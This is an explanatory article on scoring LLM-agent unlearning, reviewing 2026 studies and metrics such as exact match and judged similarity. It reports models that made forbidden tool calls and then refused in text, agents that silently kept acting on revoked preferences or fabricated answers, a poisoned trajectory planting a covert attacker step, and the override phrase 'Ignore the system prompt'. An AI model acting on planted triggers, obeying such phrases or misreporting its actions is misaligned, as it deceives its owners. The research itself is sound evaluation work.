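# How to Measure Whether an LLM Agent Has Unlearned a Behaviour

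## What does it mean for an agent to unlearn a behaviour?

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first developed it for ordinary neural networks and later applied it to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. For LLMs, the usual aim is to stop the model from producing certain text, such as a dangerous fact, a private address or a copyrighted passage. An LLM agent raises a different problem because it also takes actions, such as opening cabinets in a simulated kitchen or buying shirts in a web shop. Its owner may want it to stop doing one of these things but continue doing everything else.

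Most of the direct evidence on this problem comes from two papers. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out a general framework in *Secure Forgetting* and tested it by changing what the agent reads. In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, Shi and Wang (2026) instead changed the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The two groups disagree about what counts as unlearning, which affects what a score should measure.

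### How an agent acts, and why its runs differ

An agent works in a loop. The environment provides a state, such as a description of a room and a task. The agent passes the state to its language model, which chooses an action. The environment carries out the action and returns a reward, a number for how well the action served the task. In the version Ye and colleagues describe, the agent then saves the state, action and reward to a memory, typically a plain text file, and includes the memory's contents in later prompts. The language model itself never changes, so it receives everything the agent has learned from experience as text. Shi and Wang's agents instead learned through training on the tasks, which adjusted their models' weights, so what they learned is stored in those weights.

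ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that both papers use, gives a simple case. The agent reads that it stands in a room with a bed, a desk, five drawers, a dresser and a garbage can, and that it must put an alarm clock on the desk. It goes to the dresser, takes the clock, goes to the desk and puts the clock down. That makes four actions; in another example for the same task, the agent first opens an empty drawer and needs six. One execution of a task from start to finish is a run, and the sequence of states and actions that it produces is a trajectory. Formally, the action at step $t$ is a draw from a probability distribution,

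$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the run, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to each possible action.

Because the agent samples its actions, two runs of the same task can diverge. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than its most likely next token (a word or part of one). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, at the default temperature of 1.0, the median point at which runs of one agent first differed was token 5. At temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token, the median was still only token 56, and small differences still grew into different strategies with opposite outcomes. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, likewise found that runs usually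 diverged at the first action. The environment can add variation, since the same action may lead to different next states. Memory can too, since an agent that has just finished one run starts the next with a longer prompt.

Shi and Wang use the term "natural variability" for differences between runs that come from the model's own randomness. Before any unlearning, their household agent repeated the recorded action sequence exactly in only 33.9% of runs on cleaning tasks. Even an agent that has forgotten nothing should therefore fail to repeat the sequence exactly in about two out of three such runs.

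A run differs from an unlearning attempt, which is one try at making the agent forget, followed by a check of whether it worked. Suppose the owner instructs the agent to stay out of cabinet 6 and then watches it put away a mug. Putting away the mug is one run, and the instruction and the check together make one attempt. If the agent opens the cabinet anyway, the owner can revise the instruction, which begins another attempt, or leave the agent as it is and watch more runs. Ye and colleagues report a score after five attempts, while Shi and Wang sample five runs of each task after unlearning is over.

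### What an agent says and what it does

Behaviour unlearning concerns what an agent does, whereas knowledge unlearning concerns what a model says. Shi and Wang illustrate the difference with a poisoned trajectory. In their example, the training data include a run in which the agent puts the alarm clock on the desk but starts the microwave on the way, a covert step that serves an attacker's purpose. Because the run completes its task, training rewards all of it, including the covert step. Later, the agent picks up an egg and walks to a desk. The situation is similar, so it starts the microwave again, though the task doesn't require it. Questioning the agent about microwaves would not reveal this behaviour, because the behaviour is not a fact that the agent could recall or fail to recall.

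*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can keep acting on a revoked preference without mentioning it. The agent learned that a user wanted to avoid a certain provider, the user revoked that preference, and the agent then had to choose between this provider and a nearly equivalent one. There were 30 such episodes, each with the options in both orders. After the experimenters deleted the memory record, or told the agent to forget, it still avoided the provider every time. An agent restarted without ever seeing the preference avoided it in 32% of cases. Neither agent ever stated the revoked reason. Nor did an agent that had received no request to forget, so a search of the text would have missed the preference even there. The experiment is small and covers only the agent's running state (its conversation, notes and cached computations), not its weights.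 The agent kept avoiding the provider because it had already worked the preference into its own summaries and plans before the deletion.

Research on refusals supports the same conclusion, although these studies tested models trained to decline requests and did not try to make them forget anything. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, requests for protected data and tools that could fetch it. All six sometimes declined in their final text after already making the forbidden tool call, and 219 such cases remained even when the instructions told the model to check authorisation first. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes the same sequence, a forbidden call followed by a refusal, in models with public weights. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared matched requests in separate runs. Of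 the harmful requests that a model refused in plain chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. The 10% figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it was, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and made an unsafe call every time it did. Evaluators therefore have to read the log of an agent's actions to tell whether it has dropped a behaviour, and treat what the agent says about itself as a separate measurement.

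### Three kinds of forget target

A forget target is whatever the agent should unlearn. Ye and colleagues distinguish three kinds, and the smallest is a state: one item or place. In ALFWorld this can be cabinet 6, which the agent should never use again, whatever the task. Writing $S_u$ for the set of forgotten states, $Mem'$ for the memory after unlearning and $T$ for the probability of moving from one state to the next, they require

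$$Mem'(s)=\varnothing \ \text{ for all } s \in S_u, \qquad T(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i;Mem')=0 \ \text{ for all } s_{i+1}\in S_u,$$

and they require every other transition to keep its old probability. The condition on movement is there because a clean memory is not enough. An agent with no record of cabinet 6 could open it tomorrow and learn about it afresh.

A trajectory is a larger target for unlearning than a single action. Ye and colleagues imagine a household robot that goes from the living room to the medication cabinet whenever its owner mentions pills, so anyone who gains access to the robot can guess at the owner's health. After unlearning, the robot may still visit both places, but not in the old order. The poisoned alarm-clock run shows why the target might need to be a trajectory. Heating food requires the microwave, so banning its use would prevent legitimate tasks, and only the sequence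 is objectionable. But the formula Ye and colleagues give is stricter than their description. It sets the probability of every transition along the route to zero, so an agent that took one step of the route and then left it would already violate the formula.

Forgetting a trajectory also means different things in the two papers. For Shi and Wang, the target is one recorded action sequence for one task. In Ye and colleagues' ALFWorld example, the owner wants the agent to stop using its usual route to a cabinet, and the resulting instruction is to begin searching in the farthest places, such as the garbage can or the fridge. As Shi and Wang point out, that is a rule about how to search. An agent can follow it even if no particular sequence is forbidden, and results on one kind of target do not carry over to the other.

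The largest target is an environment or a class of tasks: every room that contains a bed, say, or every heating task. Here Ye and colleagues require that the agent's reward drop inside the environment and stay the same outside it:

$$R(s,\pi(s;Mem')) < R(s,\pi(s;Mem)) \ \text{ for } s\in S, \qquad R(s,\pi(s;Mem')) = R(s,\pi(s;Mem)) \ \text{ for } s\notin S,$$

where $S$ is the set of states in the environment and $Mem$ the memory before unlearning. In practice this covers two rather different outcomes. In a grid world the agent should blunder about as if it had never seen the place, and it may still finish the task. In ALFWorld it should leave the forbidden tasks undone.

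### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

Ye and colleagues assume that the owner can query the language model but cannot access its weights, as is usual with commercial models. In their prompt-based method, the owner first deletes the memory entries about the target. A smaller language model, the conversion model, then turns the owner's request into an unlearning prompt, which is an instruction for the agent's main model. For cabinet 6, the instruction is to remove the cabinet from the list of places where the agent can put things. To train the conversion model, Ye and colleagues had it write several prompts for each request and tried each one on the agent. They labelled each prompt as preferred or dispreferred depending on whether the agent then met the objective, and fine-tuned the conversion model to favour the preferred ones.

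Weight-based unlearning trains the language model itself. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, takes a record of the unwanted behaviour and adjusts the weights so that the model becomes less likely to produce it. Shi and Wang's own method, GiRPO (Group-injected Relative Policy Optimization), works on whole runs. For each target task the current agent produces a group of runs, and each run earns a reward. The forget trajectory joins the group as though the agent had produced it, with a reward below the worst of the real ones:

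$$r^f=\min_l r^l-\delta, \qquad \delta>0.$$

Training raises the probability of runs that beat the group's average and lowers the probability of those that fall below it, so the forget trajectory always becomes less likely. GiRPO computes this average from the real runs alone. In a toy example, four real runs earn 10 each and the forget trajectory earns 9.9. Standard scoring over all five would give each real run a score of +0.5 just for not being the forget trajectory. GiRPO gives the real runs zero and the forget trajectory −0.1, and it caps this penalty.

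Whether a new prompt counts as unlearning depends on the definition. Ye and colleagues define it by behaviour: unlearning succeeds if and only if the agent, in every state, chooses actions with nearly the same probabilities as a never-exposed agent, one that never met the forget target. In symbols, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s;x')\approx\pi_{ref}(a\mid s)$, where $x'$ is the altered prompt and $\pi_{ref}$ is the policy of the never-exposed agent. This condition does not require the weights $\theta$ to change. Shi and Wang object that an agent with unchanged weights can still reproduce the behaviour. The prompts that Ye and colleagues print give this objection some support. Their prompt for forgetting an environment lists the bed, the desk and the drawers by which the agent should recognise the place, so the agent still has a description of what it is meant to have forgotten.

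The experiment behind the objection supports it only weakly. For each target task, Shi and Wang wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before anything else) containing the forget trajectory. On cleaning tasks, exact match (the share of runs whose action sequence is identical to the one to be forgotten) fell only from 33.85% to 29.38%. When they added the sentence "Ignore the system prompt", it rose to 31.23%. The prompt had reduced exact match so little that the attack had little to undo. Ye and colleagues had published no code, so Shi and Wang tested their own version of the method, on a small model and with a narrower kind of target. Shi and Wang's claim that changes to the weights last longer is plausible, but they did not test it. They leave to future work whether prompts or further training could bring back the trajectories that GiRPO removed.

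An owner who controls the prompt and wants the robot to stop walking to the medication cabinet can focus on its behaviour, as long as the prompt stays in place. But an owner who passes the model on to other people has to worry about the weights. A score therefore applies to one combination of weights, prompt and memory, and whoever publishes it should specify all three.

### The two demands on a score

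Every score has to reflect both whether the forget target is gone and whether the agent still does the retained tasks, which are those it should do as well as before. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. An agent that stands still meets the first because it never opens cabinet 6, and an unaltered agent meets the second because it keeps all its skills. In Shi and Wang's tests, gradient ascent came close to producing an agent that does nothing. On cleaning tasks it cut exact match from 33.9% to 0.2%, which looks like nearly perfect forgetting, but the success rate on the same tasks fell from 91.5% to 0.9%. GiRPO cut exact match to 1.4% and kept the success rate at 88.4%.

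The forget target determines which tasks count as retained. When the target is a trajectory, the task itself is retained, so the agent must still get the alarm clock to the desk, but by a different sequence of actions. When the target is the class of heating tasks, the agent should fail at heating, and only the other tasks are retained. The agent's model then has to work out which tasks belong to the class, and Ye and colleagues found errors in both directions. Claude 3 Haiku, instructed to forget heating, still carried out a task to put a hot mug in a cabinet, apparently because it did not infer that the mug had to be heated first. GPT-4o mini avoided a task that only involved placing an object in a microwave, without heating it.

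## How is forgetting scored in grid worlds, household tasks, question answering and code generation?

Ye and colleagues tested their unlearning prompts in four settings: a grid with treasures, a simulated household, Wikipedia questions and programming problems. In each setting they report unlearning efficacy, which is the share of forget targets judged unlearned after five attempts, and the success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes. The events that count as unlearning a target or completing a task differ between settings.

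| Test bed | What the agent does | Forget targets | What counts as forgotten | Retained success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | Moves through a grid and collects every treasure | A cell, a route or a whole grid | Avoiding the cell or route; needing more steps in the grid | Treasures still collected; steps in other grids |
| ALFWorld | Finds, handles and places household objects | An item, an order of visits, a task category or a kind of room | Avoiding the item or order; leaving the tasks undone | Household tasks completed |
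| HotPotQA | Answers questions from Wikipedia | One question, or all questions about time | No longer answering them | Other questions answered correctly |
| HumanEval | Writes short programs | One problem, or all logic problems | No longer solving them | Other problems solved |

Ye and colleagues state a pass condition only for whole grids. The other entries in the fourth column follow from the paper's definitions and its descriptions of the targets.

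Every test used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, so the figures don't describe current systems. Most of the scoring problems below come from the design of the tests, so a newer model would not remove them.

### Three ways to write the unlearning prompt

Ye and colleagues compared three kinds of unlearning prompt. Natural-language prompts come from the trained conversion model and state the constraint in ordinary sentences. Code-based prompts express it in Python. Example-based prompts contain worked examples of the desired behaviour, from which the agent's model must infer the rule.

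For forgetting one cell of a grid, natural-language prompts reached an efficacy of 0.98 to 0.99, depending on the model, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for code and 0.76 to 0.82 for examples. Ye and colleagues attribute the weak result for examples to the lack of an explicit constraint, which seems reasonable. But natural language probably did better than code more because of training than wording. When the agent received the owner's raw request without a conversion model, efficacy on the same kind of target fell to between 0.75 and 0.78, no better than with examples. With a conversion model that had not been fine-tuned, it was 0.88 or 0.89, about the same as with code. Ye and colleagues do not say whether the code and example prompts benefited from similar training.

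### GridWorld: avoiding a cell and getting lost

Ye and colleagues built GridWorld, where each cell is empty or holds an obstacle or a treasure, and the agent has to collect all the treasures. The agent must not enter a cell it has to forget, but it may still visit the cells of a forgotten route in a different order. In both cases the agent can still finish the task by another path.

The agent collected every treasure before and after unlearning, with all three models and all three kinds of prompt. A success rate that never leaves 1.0 cannot separate a good method from a clumsy one. The number of steps tells more. These are the averages for GPT-4o mini with natural-language prompts:

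| Forget target | Steps before | Steps after, target grid | Steps after, other grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 20.1 | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Five cells | 20.1 | 25.4 | 20.0 |
| Ten cells | 20.1 | 28.8 | 20.2 |
| One route | 19.9 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Whole grid | 20.5 | 57.4 | 20.6 |

When the target is a cell or a route, forgetting it can lengthen the agent's path, because the agent has to walk around what it used to walk through. A small increase in steps is not always a good sign. With ten cells to forget, the agent that received examples needed only 22.1 steps, but its efficacy was 0.72. Ye and colleagues suggest that it was still using parts of its original routes.

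When the target is a whole grid, the extra steps are the goal, because a newcomer needs longer to find the treasures. Ye and colleagues count the grid as forgotten if the agent takes more steps than before:

$$n_{\text{after}} > n_{\text{before}}.$$

Any increase satisfies this rule, even one from 20.5 to 20.6. An agent that had forgotten a single cell, and took 22.4 steps instead of 20.1, would count as having forgotten the entire grid. If step counts vary from run to run, an agent that had unlearned nothing would also pass about half the time. With example-based prompts, Claude averaged 21.6 steps before unlearning and 22.9 afterwards in grids that nobody had asked it to forget. Those grids would count as forgotten too, although the comparison is rough because Ye and colleagues print only one "before" average for each model and method.

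Unsurprisingly, then, all nine combinations of model and prompt scored a perfect 1 on whole grids. The step counts are much better evidence. A rise from 20.5 to 57.4 steps is far too large to be noise, and the counts also show differences between methods with the same efficacy score. Agents with example-based prompts took 49 to 52 steps in the forgotten grid, while the others took 57 to 61.

Even these counts lack a reference point, because the step tables contain no never-exposed agent. Ye and colleagues instruct the agent to degrade its performance in the forgotten grid on purpose, so it could easily overshoot. An agent that wandered for 200 steps would also score 1, although a real newcomer might need 60. A stricter criterion would be

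$$|n_{\text{after}}-n_{\text{new}}|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $n_{\text{new}}$ is the average for a never-exposed agent and $\varepsilon$ is a margin that the evaluator fixes in advance.

Ye and colleagues also tested the three kinds of unlearning on a mobile robot in Gazebo, a robotics simulator. Their maps of its movements show the hoped-for results. The robot stops using a forgotten door, finds alternatives to a forgotten route and wanders in a forgotten house. They report no rates for this simulation, so it illustrates the unlearning but adds little to the measurements.

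### ALFWorld: avoiding an item and leaving a task undone

Ye and colleagues used 134 ALFWorld tasks in six categories: putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, cleaning, heating, cooling, and examining an object under a lamp. *SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, studies how well agents do such tasks and describes how they work. The agent chooses among eight kinds of action, such as "go to", "take" and "heat", in a world with more than 50 possible locations. The simulator sends a signal when the agent has completed the task, so success is easy to measure because nobody has to interpret what the agent wrote. In the *SOP-Agent* experiments, a run failed if the agent stopped, crashed or reached 50 calls to the model before that signal came.

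Household tasks have four kinds of forget target: an item (such as cabinet 6), an order of visits, a task category (such as heating) and a kind of room (such as any room with a bed). The first two work as they do in GridWorld. For the other two, the agent should leave the tasks in that category or kind of room undone, so a success signal from the simulator means the agent has failed to forget.

With natural-language prompts and a single target, retained success fell by at most five percentage points for any model. For example, GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.95 to 0.93 after it forgot an item. Efficacy was 1 for every target, model and kind of prompt, 36 scores in all, so the test may have been easy to pass.

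An agent can pass a forgetting test without having forgotten anything if the task gives it no reason to show the behaviour. A household agent, for example, has many places to go and may have no reason to open cabinet 6. To interpret a pass, the reader needs to know how often the agent used the cabinet on the same tasks before unlearning, which Ye and colleagues do not report for ALFWorld. Yao and colleagues found the same problem in AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks that the agent carries out with tools. An agent that had only been told to forget a piece of information never revealed it in the AgentDojo episodes, because the task at the end of each episode did not require it. When Yao and colleagues then asked the agent six questions meant to draw the information out, at least one succeeded in each of the 30 episodes tested.

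### When the agent was weak to begin with

An agent can also pass because it could hardly do the tasks in the first place. With example-based prompts, the ALFWorld agents completed only 7% to 42% of tasks before any unlearning, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Their efficacy was still 1 throughout. The results for forgetting one task category show how misleading this can be:

| Prompts and model | Unlearning efficacy | Task success before | Task success after |
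|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Examples, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Examples, Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Claude was failing 89% of tasks before it was asked to forget anything, which makes both efficacy and the change in task success misleading. If it was no better at heating than at other tasks, it would have left about nine out of ten heating tasks undone without any unlearning. Its task success could not fall much further either, because it completed only 11% of tasks. Someone who looked only at these two measures would prefer the examples, because forgetting was complete and the agents improved a little.

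Agents prompted with examples can do better than this. In the *SOP-Agent* experiments, a GPT-4 agent given a few examples completed 84% of 134 ALFWorld tasks. GPT-4 is a stronger model, and its prompts were presumably written to help it act rather than to make it forget. Still, the result suggests that the low scores reflect the prompts and models behind them more than the difficulty of the household tasks.

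The obvious repair is to count only what the agent could do before:

$$F=\frac{\text{forget tasks completed before and left undone after}}{\text{forget tasks completed before}}.$$

Suppose an agent completes 2 of 20 heating tasks before unlearning and still completes 1 of those 2 afterwards. A score that counts every task it fails afterwards gives it 19 out of 20. The corrected score counts only the tasks it completed before unlearning, which gives 1 out of 2, and two tasks are hardly any evidence. Because runs vary, each task should be run several times both before and after unlearning.

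Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built this correction into BEMULA, a test of agents that remember conversations with a user. Each of its 50 long dialogues has two versions. In one, the user asks the agent to forget something, such as a home address. In the control version, small talk of similar length replaces that request, and everything else is the same. The experimenters ask the agent the same question about that information in both versions, and the agent gets credit for forgetting only if it still knew the information in the control. Otherwise, as Xie and colleagues point out, a memory system that never stored the information would get a perfect score.

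Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with three language models. Under these rules, no system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. The systems either left the information open to simple attacks or deleted far more than the user had asked. BEMULA tests remembered facts, not household actions, so its results don't directly measure forgetting in ALFWorld. But an evaluator could easily apply the same control there by giving the household agent an irrelevant instruction as long as the unlearning prompt and running it on the same tasks. This would also show whether a longer prompt was enough to disrupt the agent.

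### HotPotQA and HumanEval: failing to answer

HotPotQA contains about 113,000 questions, each requiring information from at least two Wikipedia passages. Ye and colleagues treat one question as a state and the category of questions about time as an environment. For HumanEval, they treat one programming problem as a state and the category of logic problems as an environment. Retained success is the share of the other questions or problems that the agent still gets right.

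Ye and colleagues leave out trajectory unlearning for question answering and code generation because neither involves navigation or a series of decisions. Their formula forbids every transition along a trajectory. An agent that reads a question and answers it takes a single step, so there is no transition to forbid, and forgetting the trajectory would be the same as forgetting the question.

This follows from how Ye and colleagues set up the test, not from question answering itself. In the interactive version of HotPotQA used in the *SOP-Agent* experiments, the agent searches for an article, looks up keywords in it and then submits an answer. A run therefore has several steps, and an owner might well want the agent to stop following a particular chain of searches. The same is true of a coding agent that edits files and runs tests.

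Efficacy was again 1 for every model and prompt. Losses on retained questions were mostly small with natural-language prompts. After forgetting the questions about time, GPT-4o mini fell from 0.85 to 0.78 on the others, Claude fell from 0.77 to 0.76, and Llama stayed at 0.83. On HumanEval, forgetting the logic problems lowered GPT-4o mini's success on the other problems from 0.92 to 0.88. Agents with example-based prompts started at 0.89 to 0.95 on the same HumanEval test, so their efficacy of 1 is stronger evidence of forgetting than it was in ALFWorld, where they weren't competent to begin with. However, with these prompts, GPT-4o mini's success on the other problems dropped from 0.94 to 0.79.

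Ye and colleagues do not say which responses they count as forgetting a question. The agent might have declined to answer, claimed not to know or given a wrong answer. The difference matters to an owner because a confident wrong answer may do more harm than the original fact, while a refusal lets an outsider infer that there is something to hide.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, found invented answers in a related test. Their agent answers questions about 200 fictitious authors and can draw on its weights, a memory store and a local imitation of web search. The forget set has 200 questions and the retained set 3,800. After three kinds of weight-based unlearning, the agents replaced the forgotten facts with fabrications and did not refuse. Lin and colleagues score both sets by the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the reference answer:

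$$F1=\frac{2\,|T_{\text{pred}}\cap T_{\text{ref}}|}{|T_{\text{pred}}|+|T_{\text{ref}}|},$$

where $T_{\text{pred}}$ and $T_{\text{ref}}$ are the words of the two answers, with repeats counted. A low score on the forget set is supposed to show forgetting. But suppose the reference is "The author was born in Kuwait City" and the agent answers "The author was born in Mexico City". Six of the seven words agree, so the score is 0.86, although the agent has given away nothing. If the reference is just "Kuwait City" and the agent answers "He was born in Kuwait City", the score is only 0.5, although the agent has given away everything. Averages over many questions soften such errors without removing them.

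Requiring the same wording as the reference also causes errors, because it marks correct answers as wrong when they are phrased differently. In the *SOP-Agent* experiments, the standard GPT-4 agent scored 0.448 on 200 HotPotQA questions when its answers had to match the reference exactly and 0.589 by word overlap. Such an error looks like damage from unlearning on a retained question and like successful unlearning on a forget target. Ye and colleagues report higher scores than either of these with smaller models, but don't state their matching rule, so a reader can't tell how much these errors affect their results.

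HumanEval tests whether a program works, so its scores don't depend on wording. Ye and colleagues suggest that the benchmark can stand in for a case where someone prompts an agent to write malware. In that case, counting every program that fails its tests as forgetting would include malware with one bug that the attacker could quickly fix. An evaluator who cares about this case should report refusals and broken programs separately.

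### When forgetting spreads to other tasks

Over-unlearning means that the agent stops doing things that its owner wanted to keep. It shows up most clearly in ALFWorld, and mostly when there are two forget targets instead of one. Efficacy was 1 in every row of this table:

| Forgotten | Prompts and model | Retained success before | Retained success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task category | Natural language, GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.83 |
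| Two task categories | Natural language, GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Two task categories | Natural language, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| One kind of room | Code, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Two kinds of room | Code, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Two kinds of room | Natural language, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Two kinds of room | Natural language, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The success rates almost certainly cover only retained tasks, which means GPT-4o mini lost 15 points on tasks it should have kept. Ye and colleagues define the success rate over "the total number of tasks", and if that total included the forgotten tasks, forgetting alone would lower the rate. But the agent in the third row completes 92% of tasks while leaving two categories undone, so those categories could make up at most 8% of such a total. In the larger set of ALFWorld tasks that Shi and Wang used,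 the two smallest categories make up 22%.

Ye and colleagues think that GPT-4o mini and Llama interpreted the instructions too broadly when there was more than one thing to forget. They give a related explanation for the GPT-4o mini agent's drop from 0.88 to 0.71 after it had forgotten heating tasks under code-based prompts, saying that it reasoned too much and wrongly avoided the microwave. But the same model lost only two points under natural-language prompts, so the way the code expressed the rule must account for much of the drop.

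Ye and colleagues give the opposite error, in which Claude went on to put a hot mug in a cabinet, as a reason for its low first-attempt scores on items and routes. The example shows that the error can occur, but it doesn't explain those scores, because the mug belongs to the heating tasks, where Claude scored 1 at the first attempt with natural-language prompts.

Both cases show where the boundary of a behaviour becomes unclear. ALFWorld sorts tasks by the steps they require. "Put a hot mug in a cabinet" is a heating task although it doesn't mention heating, and leaving an object in the microwave is a placing task although it involves a heating appliance. The word "heating" in an unlearning request doesn't settle whether to draw the boundary this way. An owner who worries about fire might be glad that the agent avoids the microwave altogether, and would then consider its supposed mistake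 correct. Before anyone can score such a case, the owner has to specify which tasks the agent should forget, preferably with a few borderline examples.

A single average for retained success also hides which tasks got worse. Shi and Wang give results by category for one of their comparison methods, which lowered the probability of the forget trajectories from cleaning tasks while training the model on other ways to do those tasks. Success on heating tasks rose slightly, from 91.1% to 92.6%, but success on cooling tasks fell from 83.7% to 63.6%. Average success across the five retained categories, weighted by the number of tasks, fell by about eight points, so an agent used mostly for cooling tasks would lose much more than the average suggests.

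Other tests from 2026 measure over-deletion more directly. In BEMULA, Xie and colleagues ask about three facts per dialogue that no request mentioned. They ask in the control version too, so that ordinary forgetfulness does not count as damage. Yao and colleagues compare the agent's choice of tool and the details it passes to it with those of an agent restarted without the target. When they deleted the target and everything derived from it, the information no longer leaked, but the agent's actions still differed from the restarted agent's by 0.22 on average, where 0 is a perfect match. The agent had lost notes and plans that the restarted agent still had.

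Agents that can search for information can also forget too much by no longer searching for anything, which keeps them from finding the forbidden fact. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) addresses this during training. Its forget targets are the contents of books and facts about public figures, but it also trains the agent on unrelated tasks that require tools, so that the agent keeps using them for legitimate purposes. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that an agent should still complete authorised tasks with its tools after unlearning. In addition to retained questions, the evaluator needs retained tasks that the agent cannot complete without a tool, because the model may know the answers to the questions without searching.

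## How do you check that a sequence of actions has been forgotten?

When the forget target is a sequence of actions, the agent should still finish the task, so failing it doesn't show that the agent has forgotten the sequence. The evaluator has to compare the agent's new runs with the old one and decide how similar they can be if the sequence is to count as forgotten. Shi and Wang use several measures of similarity, which can disagree widely. On cleaning tasks, their method GiRPO reduced one measure by 96% and another by only 27%.

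### Success, exact match and judged similarity

Shi and Wang measure task success on the target tasks as well as on the others, to catch agents that "forget" by breaking down. Their main measure of forgetting is exact match. If $\mathbf{a}^f$ is the list of actions in the forget trajectory and $\mathbf{a}'$ the list from a new run of the same task, then

$$\mathrm{EM}(\mathbf{a}',\mathbf{a}^f)=\mathbf{1}[\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}^f],$$

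which equals 1 if both lists contain the same actions in the same order and 0 otherwise. They average this over five runs of each target task. There is no partial credit, so a run of 20 actions that differs in one of them scores 0.

For a looser comparison, they give GPT-4o mini the task and both lists of actions and ask for a similarity score between 0 and 1. They instruct the model to consider whether the two runs search similar places, perform similar kinds of action in a similar order, and have similar lengths and exploration paths. They also instruct it to tolerate reasonable differences in order or wording and to focus on the underlying strategy.

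Much of that similarity comes from the household task itself. Any agent that puts a clean apple on a side table has to find the apple, wash it and carry it to the table, so two successful runs will look alike even if neither agent has seen the other's. A working agent's lowest possible score is therefore well above 0, but nobody knows how far above. Shi and Wang also don't report checking the judge against human ratings. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) calls the reliability of such judges an open question, because their agreement with people varies a lot between tasks and models.

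### Shopping as a second test

Besides ALFWorld, Shi and Wang used a simulated online shop that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built from 1.18 million real Amazon products and 12,087 written instructions. The agent reads what a customer wants, types a search query, clicks through results and product pages, chooses options such as colour and size, and buys something. Its reward depends only on the purchase:

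$$r=k\cdot\frac{\text{requirements that the purchase meets}}{\text{all requirements}}.$$

Each attribute and option the customer asked for counts as one requirement, and so does the price limit. The factor $k$ lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. WebShop's Score is the average reward times 100, while its success rate counts only purchases with a reward of 1.

In one example, the customer has eleven requirements for a shirt: seven attributes (such as "machine wash"), three options (brown, youth fit, medium) and a price below 50 dollars. The right shirt in the wrong size gets a reward of 10/11, or 0.91, which adds to the Score but not to the success rate. Any product that meets all eleven requirements gets full reward, so an agent that has forgotten one way to succeed can still succeed in other ways.

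WebShop also shows a weakness of exact match. A search query is free text, so an agent that changes one word of its query but then makes the same clicks and buys the same shirt scores 0.

### How often an unaltered agent repeats itself

Neither test bed adds randomness of its own once the task is fixed, as far as the published descriptions go. In that case, the chance of an exact match is the product of the chances of each recorded action:

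$$P(\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}^f)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a^f_t\mid h^f_t),$$

where $h^f_t$ is the history up to step $t$ of the forget trajectory. An agent that chooses the recorded action 83.5% of the time at each of six steps will repeat the whole sequence in only 34% of runs, and longer sequences come back even less often.

The exact match rate after unlearning is informative only when compared with the rate before, which varies widely between kinds of task. Before unlearning, Shi and Wang measured 33.9% for cleaning, 32.8% for placing one object, 26.6% for heating, 19.7% for cooling, 10.7% for placing two objects and 5.5% for examining an object under a lamp. The rate for WebShop's target tasks was 19.4%. A rate of 5% after unlearning would mean that the agent had dropped most of its old sequences if the task was cleaning, but that they were almost unchanged if the task was examining an object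 under a lamp.

Other agents vary in much the same way. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotPotQA questions and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question, depending on the model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the order in which an agent calls its tools separately from the details it passes to them. Across 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, the similarity between two runs of the same agent averaged 0.87 for the order of tools but 0.69 for the details. ALFWorld actions include such details ("go to drawer 3"), and exact match requires all of them to be the same.

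Even a drop in exact match needs a control, because any further training changes an agent's habits. Shi and Wang's results include one, an agent trained only on tasks outside the target set, without any unlearning. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an ordinary training method that rewards runs for doing better than others on the same task. They conclude that standard training has no forgetting effect of its own, but exact match fell from 33.9% to 23.4% on cleaning tasks and from 26.6% to 13.5% on heating tasks. The judge's score for cleaning didn't change, so the agent was probably producing small variations on its old runs. Anyone who reports exact match should compare the unlearned agent with a control like this, as well as with the original.

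### What unlearning did to the cleaning tasks

In the most detailed comparison, all 650 cleaning tasks were targets, each with one trajectory to forget. The agent was a three-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on ALFWorld.

| Method | Exact match | Judged similarity | Task success | Success by another sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 33.9% | 83.0% | 91.5% | 57.6% |
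| GRPO on other tasks | 23.4% | 83.0% | 92.2% | 68.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
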